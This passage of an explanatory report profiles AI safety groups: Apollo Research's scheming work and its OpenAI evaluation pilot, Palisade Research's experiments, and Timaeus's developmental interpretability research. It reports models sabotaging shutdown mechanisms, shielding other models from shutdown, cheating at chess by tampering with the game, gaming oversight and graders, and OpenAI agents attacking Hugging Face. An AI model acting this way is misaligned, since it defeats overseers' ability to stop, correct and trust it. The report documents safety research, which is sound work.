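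Apollo says it ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025, so it had largely achieved its aim of working with them as an outside tester. But the tests were becoming less informative. In early 2026 Apollo declined to formally assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a case listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. The model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without much more work. Apollo had predicted this problem in 2023 and planned to address it with interpretability.

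### The end of the interpretability arm

In its first year the interpretability team published three papers. One improved a method for separating the concepts that overlap inside a network, and the other two proposed and tested a new way of dividing a network into meaningful parts. The team also began exploring tests for deception that would use a model's internal workings. It later developed "parameter decomposition", which splits the numbers that training adjusts into simpler components, in the hope that each does a recognizable job.

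By May 2026 Apollo had research teams for scheming and for monitoring, but no longer described one for interpretability. It is unclear exactly when or why the interpretability team closed. At least one of its leaders, Apollo co-founder Sharkey, went to Goodfire, an interpretability company. He is now a principal investigator there, and his team has worked on parameter decomposition. Apollo had said it would drop techniques that failed, but that seems an unlikely reason for the closure, since Sharkey chose to continue this line of research at Goodfire.

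Apart from the change of legal form, the closure is the largest departure from Apollo's founding document. Apollo had argued that audits must eventually examine a model's "internal cognition" as well as its behaviour to support strong conclusions about deception. It now relies heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. That reasoning is easier to read than a network's internal workings, but it may not reflect what the model is doing, and Apollo expects it to become less legible and less faithful.

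### From testing models to a science of scheming

In May 2026 Apollo moved tests of current models down to second priority because such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Its first priority became what it calls the science of scheming, the study of whether future models will have bad aims by default and whether training against those aims will fail.

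Apollo mainly suspects reinforcement learning on long tasks, in which a model tries many approaches and the developer rewards those that score well. A model that works for hours towards a score has more chances to discover that deceiving people, breaking rules or collecting resources raises it. It may also learn to work out who is checking and what they want to see, which Apollo calls "oversight gaming". Apollo and OpenAI had already found signs of both. As reinforcement learning went on, OpenAI's models increasingly favoured what the grader seemed to prefer over what the user had asked for or what OpenAI's leadership had said it wanted.

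Apollo presented this as a shift in its agenda, but its 2023 plan had included similar work at a later stage, studying which training methods lead to more deception. The research was difficult then because there were few real cases to study. By 2026 deceptive behaviour was appearing without anyone setting it up, which made the questions much easier to investigate. Apollo continued to run evaluations because researchers need to observe several models to tell a general pattern from a quirk of one model.

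Apollo has also kept an unusual promise from its founding document: to say publicly if its tools proved inadequate for judging dangerous models, and in that case to argue against building and releasing those models. In autumn 2026 Hobbhahn testified before the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse, and he proposed four steps to take before models learn to hide deception, according to Apollo Research's *Our blog*. Apollo's policy work has grown more than the short passage about it in 2023 suggested. It now has a governance team, whose head, Charlotte Stix, led the chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In May Apollo was about to open an office in Washington.

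### How Apollo became a company

Apollo Research (2026) announced on January 20 that it was leaving Rethink Priorities to become a public benefit corporation. It said demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also said that safety research was far behind where it needed to be, and that a company could expand faster. Finally, it expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

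The new PBC had to buy any assets it wanted from the nonprofit. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the PBC paid the nonprofit that amount. Apollo did not publish the price or name the firm, so outsiders cannot judge whether the nonprofit got a fair deal. The nonprofit's remaining money must still serve its mission, and Apollo suggested using it to support other people's work on evaluations, scheming and loss of control. Apollo had not yet decided whether or how the nonprofit would continue.

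The PBC raised a seed round led by the venture firm 50Y, with other investors including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Investors offered more than Apollo wanted to take, and Apollo did not disclose the total. The money was for a separate product team, whose product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write software so that customers can block dangerous actions or investigate them afterwards.

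Apollo created "mission seats" on its board to protect its purpose. Mission directors may put the mission first, unlike a public benefit corporation's other directors. They must be independent of both the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasts of rapid AI progress.

The board began with three seats, one of them a mission seat. If it grows to six, the sixth will also be a mission seat. Mission directors would therefore hold a third of the votes at either size, which guarantees them a say, but the other directors could still outvote them. Apollo did not say in its announcement who appoints or removes mission directors, or whether they can veto anything, such as a sale of the company. It said it was still working on further safeguards.

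### The warning of 2023

Apollo's 2023 founding document contains the best case against the conversion. Apollo wrote that it was considering a PBC, but that trying to maximize profits from auditing or interpretability tools "introduces obvious perverse incentives". It was unsure whether reducing catastrophic risks was fully compatible with making a profit, and wrote that donors or governments would ideally provide all of its funding.

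Apollo said it would first offer its product to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents. Some of these may be the same companies whose models it evaluates, and it may hesitate to embarrass a customer. Apollo could also have an incentive to overstate risks, because alarming findings about AI agents help sell software that monitors them. Investors might also press Apollo to move staff from research that benefits everyone to features that customers will pay for.

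Apollo responds that it keeps product and research separate and is expanding both. Philanthropy will continue to fund its governance work and part of its research. Apollo says it chose investors who support the mission and told its foundation funders that it might become a company. The last point is fair, since the 2023 announcement mentioned that option.

In 2023, however, Apollo had said that becoming a company would depend on how much philanthropic funding was available and whether it could find a product that made money and increased safety. It now has a plausible product, though not one of the auditing services or interpretability tools it had suggested. It is less clear that donations were too scarce. Apollo argued in January 2026 that a nonprofit would struggle to grow fast enough, but did not say that donors had turned it down. METR raised large sums in 2026 while remaining a charity.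 Apollo might not have done as well, because METR was better known and had no product to develop. Still, a shortage of donations does not seem to have forced evaluators to become companies.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, autonomous AI systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo called for embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

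OpenAI named its first four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo** would send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, or on their successors.
- **METR** would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It had also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring systems again.
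- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, would spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI itself uses to judge whether its models are aligned.
- **Goodfire** would use interpretability to monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The four agreements differ a good deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed all four choices but thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce also wrote that its access was not comparable to an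 employee's.

Apollo's assignment was the closest to its founding purpose. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team would examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. These questions cover most of a model's life, whereas Apollo's earlier tests had usually covered only the end of development.

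Apollo planned two public reports. OpenAI could ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but could not ask for removals just because a finding was unfavourable. Apollo could not publish what it learned in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. In return, Apollo had the right to tell the public about these limits and how they affected its conclusions. It called this "meta-transparency" and considered it essential to the agreement.

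Critics thought OpenAI had retreated from Altman's promise. If an employee not on an approved list contacted Apollo's team, the team had to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that such conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the employees OpenAI had fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing.

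OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could also ask to speak to people who were not on the list. This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but it leaves OpenAI in control of how much its assessors see. Apollo had warned weeks earlier, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

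The disagreement became public in early December. Alexander Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo could hardly answer its question about internal use. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the access OpenAI had initially meant to give. Chen was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two organizations were still talking. Nightingale sided with Apollo and concluded that the access was too limited to test the claims Apollo was there to assess. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded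 evaluation.

The dispute is an early test of whether Apollo would become more timid as a company. Less than a year after taking investors' money, it publicly criticized one of its most important partners, which put a project it had wanted for years at some risk. As of December 5, 2026, Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating over access.

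## Palisade Research: demonstrations for policymakers and the public

Palisade Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that looks for dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI models and shows them to officials and the public. Jeffrey Ladish, a computer security specialist, started it in 2023. METR and Apollo Research worked mostly with the companies that build AI, while Palisade wanted to reach people who had never read a paper about AI. It reached them in 2025 with two experiments, one in which AI models cheated at chess and another in which they stopped a computer from shutting down. Other researchers then questioned how much the shutdown experiment had shown.

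### A founder from computer security

Ladish had helped build Anthropic's information security programme through his consultancy, Gordian, according to SCAI's *Jeffrey Ladish* (2025). In the summer of 2023 he was a mentor at MATS, where Palisade's first two papers began. In them, Ladish, Charlie Rogers-Smith and two MATS participants, Simon Lermen and Pranav Gade, showed that once a company lets people download a model, anyone can cheaply undo its safety training.

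The earliest known statement of Palisade Research's plans is its job advertisement *Palisade is hiring Research Engineers*. It probably dates from autumn 2023, since matching text appears in HNHIRING's *November 2023* (2023), a collection of job listings. Palisade then consisted of Ladish, Rogers-Smith as chief of staff, and Kyle Scott, who handled money and operations part-time. They planned to study how people could misuse existing AI systems, and how progress in "hacking, deception, and persuasion" would affect the risk of catastrophe. They also planned to turn the results into concrete demonstrations for policymakers and the public.

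Palisade formed its own Delaware nonprofit in 2023, and the IRS recognized it as a 501(c)(3) in 2024, according to Granted AI's *Palisade Research Inc*. METR and Apollo, by contrast, started inside other charities. Palisade apparently raised its first money before the IRS recognized it, earlier than new charities usually do.

Jaan Tallinn was Palisade's first known funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $401,627 from him through Lightspeed Grants, a separate grant programme, and $164,000 through its own round. Palisade reported revenue of $669,000 for 2023, so Tallinn may have provided most of it. Palisade spent only about $120,000 that year, and its three officers took no pay, according to Lucido's *Palisade Research*.

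### Making risks visible

Ladish explained the strategy in Filan's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, an episode of the AXRP podcast. He thought people got lost in abstract arguments about superintelligence and would reason better after watching a real system do something. Palisade would show them what the previous generation of models could do, then what the current one could, and ask them to imagine a system ten times better. Ladish wanted the risks to be "legible" to legislators, journalists and farmers as well as AI researchers, because he expected decisions about advanced AI to need broad political agreement.

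In one early, harmless experiment, an AI system hired a worker through the odd-jobs site Taskrabbit to fill balloons and bring them to an address, and hired a second worker to deliver greeting cards. Ladish expected this to surprise people who didn't know that software could already hire and pay someone.

The papers on safety training were the first real test of the strategy. Ladish told Filan that most AI researchers already believed the result, but that many policymakers had never heard of it. Senator Hassan cited the work in a hearing. At a Senate forum on AI, the technology critic Tristan Harris raised it with Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, had released the models Palisade used. Zuckerberg answered that people could already find the same information online.

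Ladish conceded this about the models of 2023 but wanted to talk about future ones. He complained that people were "really anchored on the current capabilities". Demonstrations may make this worse, because Palisade can only show what existing models do, while it worries mainly about models that nobody has built yet.

### Cheating at chess

Palisade's best-known experiments tested "reasoning models", which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Palisade suspected that this training would make models pursue goals relentlessly and bypass obstacles that people would want them to respect.

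Researchers asked models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. The models had access to the computer running the game, so they could interfere with it as well as choose moves. Some altered the position on the board or disabled their opponent. Others got help from Stockfish itself, as Morris (2025) reported in *Sore loser*.

The study covered seven models. TIME, which first reported the study, wrote in February 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%, without any hint from the researchers. Older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Most attempts failed. Only o1-preview won any games by cheating, doing so in 6% of its games, according to Alfaro's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*.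 Palisade later repeated the experiment with a newer OpenAI model, o3, and found a larger effect.

Alfaro objected that the coverage implied that the models had acquired a basic form of consciousness. The experiment provides no evidence of that, and Palisade's explanation does not depend on it. A model that has learned to get results may simply treat the files of a chess game as another way to win. The models also arguably did what Palisade asked, since their task was to win and they had little chance of winning fairly. But most people given that task would assume that they had to follow the rules of chess, and an AI agent that does not make such assumptions is risky to leave alone with a more important job.

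### Would a model let itself be turned off?

The second experiment tested whether a model would allow itself to be shut down in the middle of a task. Researchers gave models a series of simple problems to solve on a computer and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown and kept working. A few did so even though the researchers had explicitly told them to allow the shutdown.

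The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that they resisted because they did not know which instruction was more important. The team ran Palisade's test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's reasoning. According to the team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

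Palisade largely agreed, replying that it had never claimed the models wanted to survive and that it also thought they were mostly trying to finish their task. It disputed only that a clearer instruction solved the problem. In follow-up tests, Palisade told models to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and to put this before "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell in most models, but o3 still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs. In xAI's Grok 4, resistance rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Palisade concluded that ambiguity could not be the whole explanation.

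DeepMind's result is good evidence against a survival instinct in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it suggests that developers can prevent some of this behaviour with one clear sentence. It does not explain Grok 4's behaviour, and it offers little reassurance to people who need an off switch, because an off switch should work even when the prompt is badly written.

A broader objection is that researchers bring out such behaviour with prompts nobody would use in real life. Apollo met the same criticism when it told models to pursue a goal above everything else. In 2026 another Google DeepMind team found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when the prompt did not stress the goal's importance, and added that businesses almost never use such language. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported that models acted to protect other models from being shut down, and one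 of the researchers, Dawn Song, said that their prompts had not stressed the goal. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had a history of good relations with, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Unusual prompts therefore explain many of the results but probably not all.

### What a demonstration can establish

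Palisade accepts part of this criticism. In its late 2025 fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, it acknowledged that most research on models' behaviour yields "existence proofs". A single game in which a model cheats shows that models can cheat, but not how often they would do so at work, or why.

Showing that something can happen is still useful for answering people who believe it can't. Palisade Research reported that the shutdown experiment had given policymakers a concrete example of the problem of controlling AI. But listeners may conclude more than the researchers found. At a House hearing, Representative Scott Perry cited Palisade and said that AI had sometimes chosen "to further its goals as opposed to the goals of the people" who wrote the code. His description is closer to a model with a will of its own than to Palisade's account of a model too focused on finishing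 its assigned task. Palisade quoted the remark in its appeal as a sign of success and did not correct it.

Palisade also has a political aim. In another job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, it described itself as "aiming to slow potentially dangerous research" and sought someone who could build demonstrations in days. A group with that aim has a reason to look for alarming cases and publish them quickly. The best protection against this is that others can repeat the experiments, as DeepMind did with the shutdown test.

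Some of Palisade's work avoids the problem by comparing models with people. In hacking competitions, contestants break into systems that organizers have deliberately made vulnerable. Palisade and the training company Hack The Box ran one in which AI agents solved 19 of 20 challenges, matching the top human teams. In a separate test on elite competitions, GPT-5 placed 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. Officials can use such results to compare AI with skilled people and track changes over time. Ladish had told Filan that research on misuse needed this kind of baseline, since a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger.

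Palisade planned to study what it calls AI drives and motivations in 2026. It would systematically vary the prompts, surroundings and versions of models to learn when troubling behaviour appears, and examine the internal workings of models that anyone can download. This is the right response to DeepMind's objection, though it is slower than a demonstration and harder to explain to the public.

### Two main donors

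Palisade's revenue in 2024 was $3,232,257, nearly five times the previous year's, according to figures from its tax filing that Siviq reproduces. Donations made up $2,887,428, and the remaining $344,829, for consulting and research, was still owed to Palisade at the end of the year. It spent $1,508,831. Palisade had three employees in the United States, while its research in Europe involved 18 people and cost about $336,000. Ladish, who worked 30 hours a week, earned $117,578, less than the lowest salary in the 2023 advertisement for research engineers.

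Most of the grants that can be traced came from two fortunes, those of Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz:

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn | $565,627 |
| June 2024 | Open Philanthropy (mainly Moskovitz's money) | $1,680,000 |
| 2024 | Tallinn | $586,000 |
| May 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,843,463 |
| 2025 | Tallinn | $10,000, plus up to $1,123,000 in matching funds |
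| 2026 | Tallinn | $482,000 |
| 2026 | Moskovitz | $1,360,000 |

The amounts for Open Philanthropy come from its page *Palisade Research General Support* and, for 2025, from the page *Palisade Research* by Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. Tallinn's later grants and Moskovitz's 2026 grant went through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Excluding matching funds, the grants in the table total about $4.9 million from Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz and $1.6 million from Tallinn.

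Palisade also had other donors. Grantable's *Palisade Research* lists seven grantmakers for 2024, led by Founders Pledge with $726,000. But several of them, such as Vanguard Charitable, pass on money as their donors direct, so the list does not show who chose to fund Palisade, and some of the money may already be in the table.

Only $10,000 of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 offer was an outright grant. To receive the rest, Palisade had to raise money from other donors, which the fund would match dollar for dollar. In December 2025 Palisade told those donors that it had about seven months of money left and that the full match, $1,133,000 including the outright grant, would help it operate through 2026 and hire more staff. By May 2026 one of its donation pages, *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world*, had collected $52,667. The total raised was probably higher,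 because Palisade had asked larger donors to write to it directly. The two grants of 2026 had no matching condition and together came to $1,842,000, more than Palisade's total spending in 2024.

Palisade's budget is small compared with METR's, and its dependence on two donors means that a change of mind by either would hurt.

### From hacking to Washington

Palisade still studies how well AI can carry out offensive hacking, as it planned in 2023. It says it also studies the "controllability" of the most advanced models, meaning whether people can direct and stop them. Persuasion and disinformation, which were prominent in the founding document, have largely dropped out of its public descriptions of its work. Its mission, which was at first mostly about what people might do with AI, is now about avoiding "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents".

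Palisade had already raised this concern in its tax filing for 2023, which mentioned the risk of humanity permanently losing power to AI. Ladish told Filan that debates about downloadable models left out the most important part if they covered only misuse. Palisade's focus shifted when models began to do worrying things without a human attacker.

The larger change was that Palisade began recruiting staff for policy and communications. In late 2024 it advertised for a policy lead and a content lead. During 2025 Dave Kasten joined to run a full-time presence in Washington, and the organization briefed dozens of policymakers, often on other groups' findings, such as METR's time horizons. In 2026 it advertised four more policy jobs, including one to lead its work with Congress. Palisade reported no lobbying in its 2024 filing. It has since said that it wants to help policymakers draft proposals.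 As a 501(c)(3), it must keep any lobbying to a minor part of its work.

Petr Lebedev, a former writer and director at the science channel Veritasium, leads a new team that makes videos for the public. The team's videos got 800,000 views on Instagram in a little over a month. Palisade has also taken its message to audiences that rarely hear from AI researchers, including listeners of Steve Bannon's programme *The War Room*.

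After hacking, Palisade planned to study self-replication, the question METR's founders had started with in 2022. Palisade said it chose the subject because of the danger and, unlike METR, because policymakers found the risk easy to understand.

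## Timaeus: a mathematical research programme on a small grant

Timaeus was a nonprofit that used singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to study how AI models develop during training. METR, Apollo Research and Palisade mostly tested how finished models behave, whereas the founders of Timaeus wanted to know how training produces that behaviour. They started in October 2023 with $142,000, less than a tenth of Apollo's first grant from Open Philanthropy. By August 2026 Timaeus had merged into Resolution, a new nonprofit with a grant of up to $160 million.

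### From a summit to an organization

The idea came from Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. His field, algebraic geometry, studies the shapes that polynomial equations describe. Murfet recalled in *Embryology of AI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that his work had nothing to do with AI until he read Sumio Watanabe, the founder of singular learning theory. Watanabe, he said, had found that a deep part of algebraic geometry was central to statistics. Murfet sketched how the theory might help with alignment. Jesse Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel then introduced it to safety researchers in a series of essays.

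Planning for an organization began in June 2023, the same month a summit on the theory opened in Berkeley with about 40 people attending in person and 140 online. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues published the resulting research programme, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), on July 12. They then asked donors on Manifund to fund its first phase, a six-month project to test whether the programme was viable. They had no other funding yet but had applied to Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

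Timaeus announced itself in late October. Hoogland, the executive director, had a master's degree in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam, had co-founded a health-technology startup and had taken part in MATS. Stan van Wingerden, who ran operations and finances, had the same degree and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. Gietelink Oldenziel, who handled strategy and outreach, was a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics. Murfet kept his university post. One version of the announcement lists him as research director, while another credits him with establishing the research agenda but omits him from the core team.

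Timaeus is named after a dialogue in which Plato matches the classical elements to regular solids. The founders admitted that Plato was wrong about this, but they shared his hope that mathematics could explain nature.

Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch led the $142,000 grant on Manifund. Hubinger had supervised Hoogland at MATS and was one of Timaeus's two advisers, so he knew the work well but was not a detached judge of it. Ashgro was the fiscal sponsor. Timaeus said it could use another $500,000 immediately and would try to raise $1–5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if the research went well.

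The founders also acknowledged that a better theory of learning might help companies build stronger AI. They planned to assess that risk confidentially and decided project by project whether to publish.

### Measuring how complex a solution is

Training a neural network adjusts numbers called parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are. Many different parameter settings may do almost equally well. Singular learning theory measures the volume of these near-optimal settings and how quickly it shrinks as the allowed loss approaches the minimum.

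Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. When ε is small, V(ε) grows roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Some models also have a slowly changing logarithmic factor.

In a model with a single parameter, w, and a loss of w², the loss is at most ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). That interval is 2ε^(1/2) wide, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, w can lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4.

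Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the standard a hundred times stricter. The interval shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02 in the first model, but only from about 0.63 to 0.2 in the second, because w⁴ is much flatter near zero. A flat valley leaves more room for error, so specifying a good value of w takes less information. This is why a lower learning coefficient means a simpler solution.

In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, the loss rises like w² in every direction and λ is d/2, so complexity depends only on the number of parameters. In a neural network, many changes to the parameters have no effect on what the network does, and Murfet calls the usual picture of training, a ball rolling into a smooth bowl, "maximally misleading". Suppose a model multiplies its input by a × b, and the right answer is always zero. Any pair in which a or b is zero is perfect. On a graph, these pairs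 form a cross, and the point where its two lines meet is a singularity. There λ is 1/2, compared with 1 for an ordinary model with two parameters. A network with a billion parameters can likewise be far simpler than an ordinary model of the same size.

Researchers estimate the local learning coefficient, which describes the neighbourhood of one trained model, because nobody can directly measure a volume in a billion dimensions. They move the model's parameters about at random while pulling them back towards their starting values, and record how far the loss rises. If it rises a lot, few nearby parameter settings keep the loss low, and the coefficient is high.

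### Why learning might happen in stages

The theory also gives a reason to expect sudden changes. It describes Bayesian learning, in which a learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the parameters and updates those probabilities as data arrive. Watanabe's free energy formula scores each region of parameter settings at roughly nL + λ log n, where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss, and a lower score is better. The first term penalizes inaccuracy and grows in proportion to n. The second term penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly.

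Suppose solution B is more accurate than solution A by 0.01 per example, but its learning coefficient is higher by 5. With 3,000 examples, B gains 30 points for accuracy and loses about 40 for complexity. The odds depend exponentially on the difference, so they favour A by more than 20,000 to 1. With 5,000 examples, B gains 50 and loses about 43, and the odds favour B by more than 1,600 to 1. The learner switches from the simple solution to the accurate one within a fairly narrow range around 4,200 examples, a jump that physicists call a phase transition.

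The founders bet that much of the structure inside neural networks forms this way. They called their programme developmental interpretability, after developmental biology, which explains an animal by following its growth from an embryo. If a network acquires its abilities in a manageable number of steps, researchers can study the steps one at a time instead of trying to understand billions of finished parameters at once. They might also notice deceptiveness while it is forming and stop the training run.

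Some evidence supported this. The components that let a language model complete a repeated name such as "Mrs Dalloway" seem to appear fairly abruptly during training. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought the founders had understated their case. He argued that sudden changes matter most for safety because people can see where a model is heading when it changes slowly.

Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways the programme could fail. Transitions might be too rare to explain most of a network, or so frequent that nobody could sort the important ones from the rest. Each transition might involve most of the network, which would leave researchers with the original problem. Or the structures might be too isolated from each other for researchers to combine them into an account of the whole model.

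The theory also had a gap in that it describes Bayesian learning, while companies train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path downhill through the parameter settings. Bayesian learning would take far too much computation. Hoogland and colleagues conceded that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for a single particle, which is what one training run resembles. But they conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training were true transitions in Watanabe's sense, since the same landscape shapes both gradient descent and Bayesian learning. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical approaches to alignment, later called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field but named this gap as one of two missing pieces. The other was an explanation of what makes neural networks special among the many models the theory covers. She also thought the theory's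 account of generalization, meaning how a model behaves on inputs it was not trained on, deserved more emphasis than phase transitions.

### Are they really phase transitions?

A reader on the forum LessWrong raised a similar objection to the launch announcement. Many networks have S-shaped loss curves, in which the loss stays level, falls quickly and levels off again. Such curves do not establish a phase transition in the physics sense, which involves a change in the minimum of some form of energy. A network could produce one simply because an ability needs several parts, each of little use until the others are in place.

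The team replied by separating two meanings of the term. In a "dynamical" transition, the training path lingers near one solution and then moves to another. In a "Bayesian" transition, probability shifts between solutions as the number of examples grows, as in the calculation above. According to the theory, if training moves to a better solution with a higher local learning coefficient, a matching Bayesian transition should exist once there is enough data. Researchers can check the condition on the coefficients by estimating both. The team had done this in a toy model, but acknowledged that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in realistic networks.

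This was a good answer because it replaced an argument about words with a measurement. In its first progress report, in February 2024, Timaeus listed two doubts: whether the measurement would work in larger networks, and whether important structure really forms in transitions.

The first test used deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. They are too simple to be useful, but mathematicians can calculate their learning coefficients exactly, so researchers can check estimates against the true values. The estimates were accurate in networks of up to 100 million parameters. For language models, whose true learning coefficients are unknown, Timaeus could check only whether the estimate changed when what the model had learned changed. It found that this happened in models of up to 3 million parameters.

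Timaeus tested the second doubt mainly on the same 3-million-parameter language model. The model developed in distinct stages that corresponded to patterns in the text, beginning with common word pairs and later including the trick for completing repeated phrases. Some stages barely showed in the loss, although the local learning coefficient changed substantially. Because a stage could take many training steps, Timaeus stopped calling them phase transitions and borrowed the term "developmental stages" from biology.

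Timaeus concluded that it had validated the basic premises of its agenda. As in 2023, it did not expect all structure to form in stages, but it now believed that "enough important structure" did to make the approach viable. This reading of the results is reasonable but generous. Timaeus had set no threshold for success in its funding application, two of the four papers behind the report had been mostly or entirely complete before the launch, and 3 million parameters is tiny for a language model. The change of term also weakened Wentworth's argument, which depended on the changes being sudden. Timaeus now had a different and perhaps better argument, that a network can reorganize itself while the usual measure of its progress hardly changes.

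### Larger models

Later experiments made the theory more convincing. In one, researchers trained small networks to predict the next point from a few points that followed a straight-line rule. The networks could learn a general method that works for any rule, or memorize the particular rules used in training, which gives more accurate predictions on those rules. They memorized the rules when there were few and kept the general method when there were many. In between, they learned the general method first and later switched to memorization. The free energy formula would predict this switch, because memorizing more rules takes a more complex solution, which the formula favors only once the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity.

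In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured individual attention heads in a two-layer language model. This let them track the heads as they developed different functions, such as matching brackets, or specialized in computer code.

By February 2025 Timaeus could estimate the coefficient in models with billions of parameters. The team had feared that larger models would require too many random samples to be practical, but a few hundred were often enough. Later that year it was working with 7-billion-parameter models. Murfet told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody expected to see hundreds of clear steps in the training of a large model, where progress looks smooth overall. Researchers would need more precise tools to detect the underlying stages.

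Timaeus planned to reach tens of billions of parameters in 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions, the size of the most advanced models. In mid-2026 its leaders still described its applications as "at billion-parameter scale", so it probably fell short.

The approach spread beyond Timaeus. Adam Gleave of FAR AI credited the team with popularizing the study of networks throughout their training, and Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* put the number of full-time researchers in the area at 10 to 50. Gleave remained cautious about the mathematics because he had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain very little in practice, and he wanted stronger evidence before accepting this one. He informally advised Timaeus and rented Hoogland a desk, and he disclosed both when he supported Timaeus's next application.

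### A proposal that got an eighth of its money

Timaeus had hoped to raise $1–5 million in the spring of 2024 but did not. By the middle of that year it had secured about $800,000 since its launch, from Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and AISTOF, which would last until January 2025. It was paying well below the usual rates for AI safety research and worried about losing good people.

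In Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, an application on Manifund, the team asked for another $670,000 to apply its methods to practical problems. It proposed four main projects:

- **Deceptive alignment:** find out why training against a harmful behaviour sometimes only hides it. One suspected reason is that hiding the behaviour is a simpler change than removing it, and simplicity is what the learning coefficient measures.
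- **Backdoors:** detect hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger, by looking for unexpected changes in the coefficient when the inputs change slightly.
- **Jailbreaks:** study how a model's way of computing changes when a user fills a very long prompt with examples of bad behaviour.
- **An understanding-based evaluation:** judge a model by how it reaches its answers as well as by the answers themselves. Timaeus had named such tests as a goal in its launch announcement, and planned to build this one last, using the results of the other three.

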